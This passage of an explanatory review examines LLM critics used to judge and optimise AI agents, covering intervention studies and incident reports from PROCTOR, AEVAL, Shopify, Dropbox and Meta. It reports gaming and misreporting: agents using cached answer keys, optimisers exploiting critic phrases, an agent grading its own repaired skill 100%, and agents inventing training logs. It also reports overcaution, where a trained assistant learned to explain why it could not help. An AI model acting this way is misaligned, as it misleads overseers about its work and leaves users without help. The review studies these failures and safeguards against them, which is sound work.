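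This is partly due to the labels, which on Mind2Web mark any action that differs from the recorded one as wrong, even if it would also have worked. With more lenient labels, the bank's Brier score was 0.159, better than the 0.217 for a constant prediction. But GPT-5.4 supplied those labels too, so the critic and the labeller may make the same errors.

The researchers replaced the model's labels in the bank with the benchmark's own to see what better labels would add. The calibration error fell only from 0.176 to 0.169 on Mind2Web, but from 0.183 to 0.154 on AMEX, a benchmark of phone apps. Correct labels may therefore be worth collecting for some tasks but not others.

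The bank's scores were moderately useful for directing a reviewer. In a simulation on Mind2Web, a perfect reviewer corrected the three least confident steps of each task, which raised the share of tasks with every step correct from 2.1% to 23.7%. Choosing the steps by the agent's own word probabilities gave 20.7%, so most of the gain came from having a perfect reviewer. Choosing steps that were wrong gave 34.9%.

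In a more realistic test, GPT-5.4 reconsidered the half of its actions with the lowest confidence, and the share of correct actions rose from 18.3% to 25.6%. Reconsidering a random half raised it to 21.5%. More than four fifths of the original actions were wrong, so reconsidering could change few correct actions to wrong ones. This risk is greater for an agent that is usually right.

### Failures rescued and successes disrupted

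Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured this risk in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small critic to predict from each step whether the agent would fail the task, and its AUC on new tasks was 0.94. If the predicted chance of failure exceeded 0.6, the system could intervene, up to three times per task, by either undoing the agent's last action (a rollback) or adding a warning to its context. The researchers tried both interventions with raw and calibrated scores.

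| Benchmark and agent | No critic | Rollback, raw | Rollback, calibrated | Warning, raw | Warning, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 54.7% | 51.3% | 49.7% |
| HotpotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 68.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% | 36.7% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.0% | 15.3% | 13.4% |

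The agents did no better with any version of the critic than without it on HotpotQA or on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The critic helped a little on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks that the agents nearly always failed.

The balance depends on three rates. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without the critic, r the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it disrupts. The success rate then changes by

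p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d).

In one run of Qwen on 100 HotpotQA questions, the agent alone failed 42. The critic's interventions rescued 7 of these failures and disrupted 11 of the 58 successes, for a net loss of four tasks. The rescue rate r was therefore 0.17 and the disruption rate d was 0.19, so intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 53% of the time. In a pilot on ALFWorld, r was 0.12 and d was 0.56, so intervention would help only if the failure rate was above 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, and intervention raised its success rate by 4.7 points.

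All the disruptions the researchers examined began in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. In one case, Qwen immediately identified which actor from *Roseanne* was in *Scream 2*. The critic intervened, the agent started searching, the critic flagged the search as well, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. On HotpotQA, the share of tasks that MiniMax left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, which accounts for much of its drop in success. More detailed feedback, written by the agent's own model, helped Qwen but reduced MiniMax's success rate further, from 36.7% to 24.7%.

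Calibration made no consistent difference to success on HotpotQA, changing it by between −1.6 and +2.0 points across the six comparisons. It used temperature scaling, which is a Platt fit with b = 0 and a = 1/T. With a fixed cut-off of 0.6, this is equivalent to keeping the raw scores and moving the cut-off. For the fitted values of T, the equivalent raw cut-off is 0.97 for GLM, 0.72 for Qwen and 0.60 for MiniMax. Calibration therefore made the critic intervene far less often with GLM and hardly changed its behaviour with MiniMax.

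A calibrated score would be more useful if the cut-off depended on how often interventions help or harm the agent. For a single task, intervening is worthwhile if the predicted chance of failure exceeds d/(r + d), with both rates measured on tasks where the critic intervenes. This cut-off differs between agents, and 0.6 is probably much too low for MiniMax, which is easily disrupted.

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends mainly on how the agent responds to interruptions, so accurate prediction is not enough. Their strongest evidence is a calculation that assumes the critic intervenes only on tasks the agent would otherwise fail. Success on HotpotQA then rises by only 4.0 to 7.7 points, because the agent still fails most of those tasks.

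But the critic's predictions were probably much less accurate in use than an AUC of 0.94 suggests. In the Qwen run above, the critic intervened at least three times on 78 of the 100 tasks, although the agent alone failed only 42. It must therefore have interrupted at least 36 tasks that the agent would have solved. The AUC also pooled 1,372 steps from 21 test tasks, and every step carried the label of its whole trajectory, so the AUC may mainly reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. Qwen succeeded on 51% of tasks when the critic chose when to intervene, and on 49% when interventions came at random moments at the same rate.

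A more selective critic might do better. If the original critic disrupted 11 of the at least 36 successes it interrupted, its disruption rate was at most 31%. At that rate, a critic that interrupted only 10% of the 58 successes would disrupt about two. If it still rescued the same seven failures, the net gain would be five tasks in 100, most of what perfect prediction could achieve.

Vasudev and colleagues instead prefer to let the agent finish two attempts and then choose between them. Perfect choices would raise success on HotpotQA by 6.7 to 11.0 points, but the method also needs a good critic. When a language model chose between the final answers, it was right only 51.7% of the time.

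They recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the critic, before deployment. This is sensible, but a pilot that small can detect only large effects. The ALFWorld pilot's rates match 16 failures rescued and 9 successes disrupted in 150 runs. If the intervention had no net effect, a split at least this favourable would occur about 11% of the time. The disruption rate d also rests on only 16 successes, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.77. In the full test, rollback with raw scores gained 2.1 points. The best of the four versions gained 2.8 points (p = 0.014), which is not significant at the 5% level after correction for four comparisons.

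On tasks without a verifier, humans would have to judge the results of both runs, which means 100 outputs for a pilot of 50 tasks. Using the critic's own verdicts instead would be risky, because a critic that wrongly flags a good answer may also count the new answer as a rescue.

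## Reports from deployed optimisation loops

Companies that optimise agents in production rarely run controlled comparisons of their critics, but some have published accounts of what went wrong. One of the most detailed concerns PROCTOR, a system that rewrites agents' prompts to raise their scores. It grew out of months of automatic prompt rewriting in contract analysis, compliance review and code quality, on ten suites of test cases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, by PROCTOR's developer (Wahi, 2026), presents the incidents as evidence that optimisers exploit critics and can make agents worse, but not as a controlled estimate of how far score and quality diverge.

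### How PROCTOR accepts a change

One component, the orchestrator, runs all the tests and is the only one that can change a prompt. The other roles go to language models that only read and write text. Before the first round, the orchestrator sets aside some test cases that these models never see. Each round then has five steps:

1. The orchestrator runs the agent on the remaining cases and collects the failures.
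2. One model diagnoses the failures, and a second drafts a change to the agent's prompt.
3. The orchestrator runs four mechanical checks. It rejects a change that adds more than one example, edits more than two instructions (five for a restructuring), tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the required output format.
4. A third model, the Teacher, judges whether the change will generalise and whether the agent can follow it. If the Teacher objects, the second model can revise the draft, up to a limit of three attempts.
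5. The orchestrator applies the change, reruns the cases and reverts the change if the pass rate falls.

A mechanical rejection is final, even if the Teacher approves the change. The Teacher is a critic that reads only the proposed text, so only the fifth step measures the change's effect.

Some suites also contain a case that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score triggers an audit. (In early runs, agents found cached answer keys and scored 100% on a contract suite where they otherwise scored 68.1%.)

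### Errors that steered the optimiser

Most of the failures happened before these safeguards existed. The critic scored code too generously. One service would eventually crash because it reserved memory in a busy loop and never released it. The critic gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. The critic also gave a 4 to a library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and praised its error handling as defensive. The critic had found the relevant code but misjudged it, so telling it to look more carefully would probably not have helped.

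An optimiser can find a critic's weaknesses without being told about them. One critic graded the agent's explanations and favoured certain stock phrases, so the optimiser made the agent open every explanation with them. Wahi reports that the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in identifying defects didn't change. The size of the distortion is hard to establish because the critic had also been failing correct explanations that lacked a stock phrase. The original 23.1% was therefore probably too low, and 80.0% could even be closer to the true figure. But once every explanation contains the phrases, the score no longer helps to tell good explanations from bad ones.

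A third failure came from incorrect labels. A program converted reviewers' comments into labels by looking for a particular string, and marked a clause as compliant if the string was missing. The agent correctly flagged one contract for lacking required tax clauses, but the label made this look like a false alarm, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. This change raised the score but made the agent worse. Correcting the critic's scores with these labels would have preserved the error.

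In one case, an optimiser tuning the critic itself replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The critic's answers no longer had the expected format, and the program that read them silently gave every item a default score of 3. The original critic had given too many 4s and 5s, so the constant 3 reduced the mean error against human scores from 0.96 to 0.92. The selection rule therefore promoted the placeholder, and only a human audit caught the problem. A critic that gives every item a 3 has an AUC of 0.5, so testing how well it ranked outputs would have exposed the fault.

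*How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026) describes a critic at Dropbox that rates search results from 1 to 5. Dropbox counted any unreadable answer from the critic as completely wrong, but the optimiser still found shortcuts. It copied usernames and phrases from the training examples into the critic's prompt, and it sometimes changed the rating scale to 1–3 or 1–4, until Dropbox added rules against both.

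A single score that combines readability and accuracy can also mislead. Gemma 3 12B, a small model, gave 358 unreadable answers out of 856 before tuning and 9 after. Its error, measured as the mean squared gap from human ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 46.9 to 17.3. If each unreadable answer counted as an error of 100, the error on the readable answers rose from about 8.7 to 16.4. Better formatting would then explain the entire improvement, although the newly readable answers may have been to harder questions. For gpt-oss-120b, a stronger open model, tuning cut the error from 8.83 to 4.86.

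### Six rounds of tuning the critic

PROCTOR's developer also tried to make the code critic agree better with reference scores for 54 code repositories. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Round | Change to the critic | Exact agreement | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% (25 of 54) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 44.4% (24) | 0.69 |
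| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in services | 46.3% (25) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Written verification steps | 44.4% (24) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for leaks in user interfaces | 42.6% (23) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% (28) | 0.57 |

The last change put the reasons before the score in the output and kept the rubric's wording the same. A language model writes its answer from start to finish, so if the score comes first, the reasons that follow can only justify it.

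Round 6 had a net gain of five repositories over round 5 and three over the original rubric. Even if all five differences went the same way, chance would produce a split that one-sided about 6% of the time. The earlier rounds differ from one another by only one or two repositories, which shows that these four rubric edits had no large effect, but not that rubric edits are useless in general. In other tests, asking for reasons first helped in some cases but not others. It is still worth trying because the change takes little effort.

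An earlier result looks like clear overfitting. The critic matched the labels exactly on 80% of the 15 repositories used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of all 54. If the 54 include those 15, it matched the labels on 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

However, human experts scored only 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model calibrated to those experts scored the other 39. If the 15 tuned repositories are the ones that humans scored, as seems likely, the drop also reflects the switch from human to model labels, and some of it may be disagreement between two models. The table above has the same problem, since it mostly measures agreement with a model's labels.

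### Limits of the mechanical checks

PROCTOR's safeguards recorded 13 rejections or reversions in about 50 rounds.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The change told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| The change replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| The agent passed the impossible case | 1 |

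The mechanical checks clearly stopped only three harmful changes, fewer than the total suggests. The Teacher and the checks had both approved the six changes in the first row, and only rerunning the cases revealed the damage. One of those changes cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%, which would mean five more failures in a suite of nine cases. The two rejections for too many examples occurred because the drafting model's instructions allowed three examples and the check allowed one. The last two rows seem to be the original incidents with the empty rubric and the leaked answers, and a human audit caught the empty rubric.

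Rerunning the cases helps only if the score is accurate. Deleting the tax rules would probably pass every safeguard again, because the edit is short, adds no examples, keeps the output format and raises the score. If the same faulty program labelled the held-out cases, the score would rise on those too. An instruction to use phrases that the critic scores highly could pass for the same reasons, unless the Teacher detected it.

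The design also has no mechanism for correcting a critic that treats a typo as more serious than an illegal contract term, or that fails correct reasoning phrased in unfamiliar words. It only partly addresses leniency, and there is no measurement of how much it helps. Wahi adds that limiting the edits per round doesn't limit the total change over many rounds, and that passing a format check is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

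The best evidence that PROCTOR's improvements generalise comes from its largest suite, which had 100 cases. One optimisation run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain was two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite often changes the result by one case. Most other suites had fewer than 20 cases, and any held-out sets had four to eight.

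All of these results come from single runs by one developer using one family of models, and the systems are not public. Because each failure has a traceable cause, the results establish that these failures happen, but not how common they are or how much the safeguards improve the loop.

### An agent that repaired the skill it was testing

A critic can also give an accurate score to the wrong thing. *AEVAL* (Anand, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system at NVIDIA that tests a skill whenever a developer changes it. In one test, the same agent ran and graded the skill. The skill failed because a configuration entry was missing, so the agent added the entry, ran the skill again and gave it 100%, using checks it had written after seeing the corrected output. The repaired skill worked, but users would have received the unrepaired one.

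AEVAL now separates running a skill from grading it. The system writes the checks before the skill runs, and a grader without the tools to change anything reads the record of the run. If a check succeeded only because of a repair, the grader must fail it. Anand and colleagues tried this on an image-segmentation skill that used the wrong names for its commands. An agent grading its own run gave the skill 100%. Under the new procedure, the system recorded three initial errors and two repairs, and the grader failed the checks that depended on the repairs. The pass rate was lower, but the paper doesn't give the figure.

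Other incidents also showed the need for this rule. In two later runs of another workflow, the agent made five and six repairs. When a computing cluster was unavailable, agents also invented training logs and passed them, until the developers told them to record the failure instead. That ban still relies on the agent following the instruction.

Using a separate grader stops an agent from hiding its repairs, but the grader is still a language model with its own biases. Anand and colleagues ran the same skill three times with a Claude agent and three times with a GPT agent. Both agents found the same underlying problems, but the Claude agent classed an average of 41% of its suggested fixes as serious enough to block the change, compared with 82% for the GPT agent. The choice of model could therefore decide whether a change goes through, and without human labels there is no way to tell which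 standard is better.

Google recommends a similar separation to its cloud customers. In a worked example with a sample travel agent and simulated users, *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* (Melnyk and Dai, 2026) keeps the model that proposes a fix separate from the critics that grade it, and a human approves each change. The share of trips in which the agent ignored a user's revision fell from 21% to 5% after a fix that added three sentences. These figures match a drop from four cases to one among about 19, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.34). One of the critics also marked legitimate tool calls as forbidden because it had not received the descriptions of the agent's tools. The remedy is to give the critic that information, which correcting its scores would not do.

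### Optimising against critics tuned to human labels

The critic for Sidekick, Shopify's assistant for people who run online shops, agreed with humans unusually well, but the assistant still learned to exploit it during training. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* reports that at least three product experts labelled each conversation in a sample from real use. The developers rewrote the critic's prompt until its agreement with the experts rose from 0.02 to 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.69.

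The developers then used such critics and automated syntax checks as the reward for reinforcement learning. The model learned to explain why it couldn't help instead of attempting hard tasks. When asked to find customers with enabled accounts, it searched for customers with the tag "enabled" instead of using the account-status field. A syntax check can't catch this error because the query is well formed.

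The developers updated both the critics and the checks to recognise these tricks. The critics' average correlation with humans rose from 0.66 to 0.75, and the checks' accuracy rose from about 93% to 99%. After these updates, the quality of Sidekick's conversations matched that of a version trained on example answers, but nothing in the account shows that training on the critics' scores beat this simpler method.

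A critic can agree with people and still be easy to exploit. Wahi points out that a class of errors can be too rare to affect a critic's measured agreement and still dominate after optimisation. In Wahi's numerical example, the agent has five possible outputs, and the critic's scores are within 0.1 of the true quality for 96% of what the agent normally produces. But 1 in 200 of the outputs it produces is truly worth 0.1 and gets a perfect 1.0.

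The critic's average error in this example is less than 0.01, so correcting for it would change almost nothing. A random sample of 50 outputs would miss the worst error 78% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring of 8 drafts raises the true quality from 0.31 to 0.68, but choosing from 1,000 lowers it to 0.10, because the drafts then almost always include the overrated output, which gets the highest score. Labelling an agent's ordinary outputs is therefore not enough to validate a critic for heavy optimisation. Developers also need to label the outputs that the optimiser favours.

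Two other companies report improvements from the same method, but neither account rules out this problem. At Dropbox, human evaluators scored a small set of internal chats and explained their scores. *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026) describes how the scores and explanations were used to tune critics, which then guided the rewriting of a chat agent's prompt. At launch, incomplete answers fell by 26%, and missed parts of requests fell by 13%.

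Jumani and Meyerzon don't give the number of labels, the critics' agreement with humans, or who counted the failures after launch. If the same critics counted them, some of the improvement may reflect the critics' bias. The new prompt made answers 9.8% shorter, so the improvement didn't simply come from critics preferring long answers. An outside measure, like the sales figures in the PRECISE test, would have shown whether the improvement was real.

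The other report comes from a grocery-shopping assistant built by DoorDash and Metis, in which several agents share the work. Herrera, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Build, Judge, Optimize*, had a critic answer yes-or-no questions about each session, such as whether the cart contained everything the customer wanted. Tuning on human labels raised the critic's weighted agreement with people from 88.5% to 93.5%. (They also quote a rise from 84.1% to 91.4%, which is the plain average without the safety questions.)

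Rewriting all the agents' prompts together scored 84.7% on 238 held-out sessions, against 77.1% for rewriting each agent's prompt separately. The critic assigned both scores, and simulated customers supplied the replies wherever the new conversation departed from the recorded one. The 7.6-point lead is only slightly larger than the critic's remaining 6.5% disagreement with humans, and the critic's errors may have differed between the two versions.

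The largest gain, 12 points, was on safety, where the critic had agreed with humans 100% of the time even before tuning. The labelled sessions may have contained few safety failures, in which case this agreement is weak evidence that the critic can recognise one.

### Merged and abandoned code as labels

Fresh labels for every version are expensive, so Meta tried to get them from engineers' ordinary work. In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that proposes changes to make code run faster, and a critic that helps a team decide which changes to publish for review. A change counted as good if engineers merged it and bad if it was abandoned.

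These labels are noisy because engineers also abandon good changes, for example when someone else has already fixed the problem. A second model therefore read each change and its outcome, and dropped the change from the training data if nothing in the code explained the outcome. An optimiser then rewrote the critic's prompt to make its judgements match the remaining labels. The table compares the critic before and after this rewrite, and its last column uses Scott's π, another measure of agreement beyond chance.

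| Test set | Merged changes passed | Abandoned changes passed | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current workflow, 17 unseen changes | 6 → 8 of 8 | 5 → 4 of 9 | 0.16 → 0.51 |
| Same, plus 26 changes used to choose the prompt | 12 → 18 of 20 | 12 → 11 of 23 | 0.07 → 0.38 |
| Older workflow, 16 changes | 6 → 5 of 8 | 2 → 5 of 8 | 0.50 → −0.02 |

The new critic outperformed the previous one on current changes but did no better than chance on older ones, where the previous critic still worked well. This is direct evidence from a deployed system that a critic can lose its calibration when the agent changes. But the samples are tiny, and the gain on the 17 unseen changes is a net three verdicts.

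Nearly all of the improvement came from rejecting fewer good changes. The new critic still passed almost half of the abandoned changes, a false-pass rate too high for it to reliably remove failing skills from a library. This was acceptable to the team, which mainly wanted to avoid losing good changes.

The method for cleaning the labels has the same bias. When Shahidi and colleagues deliberately reversed a quarter of the labels, the second model reduced the share of wrong labels from 24.9% to 20.4%, but it kept 19 of the 22 bad changes mislabelled "good". A critic trained on these labels can learn to approve bad changes.

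Labels from ordinary work can also become circular. Once a team sees the critic's verdicts, they can influence which changes it abandons, and therefore the labels themselves. Shahidi and colleagues checked for this and found that 36 of the 43 current changes predated the team's use of the critic. The improvement was slightly larger on those 36.

Another of their experiments tested whether people could have supplied better labels. Two teams of engineers read 56 code patches written by an agent, spending about five minutes on each. Hidden tests had already marked the patches as right or wrong, but the engineers didn't see the results. Of the 36 patches that had failed, one team recognised 3 as incorrect and the other recognised 4. The teams called most of the rest correct or said they couldn't tell. A critic tuned to their verdicts would have learned to pass nearly all of the failures.
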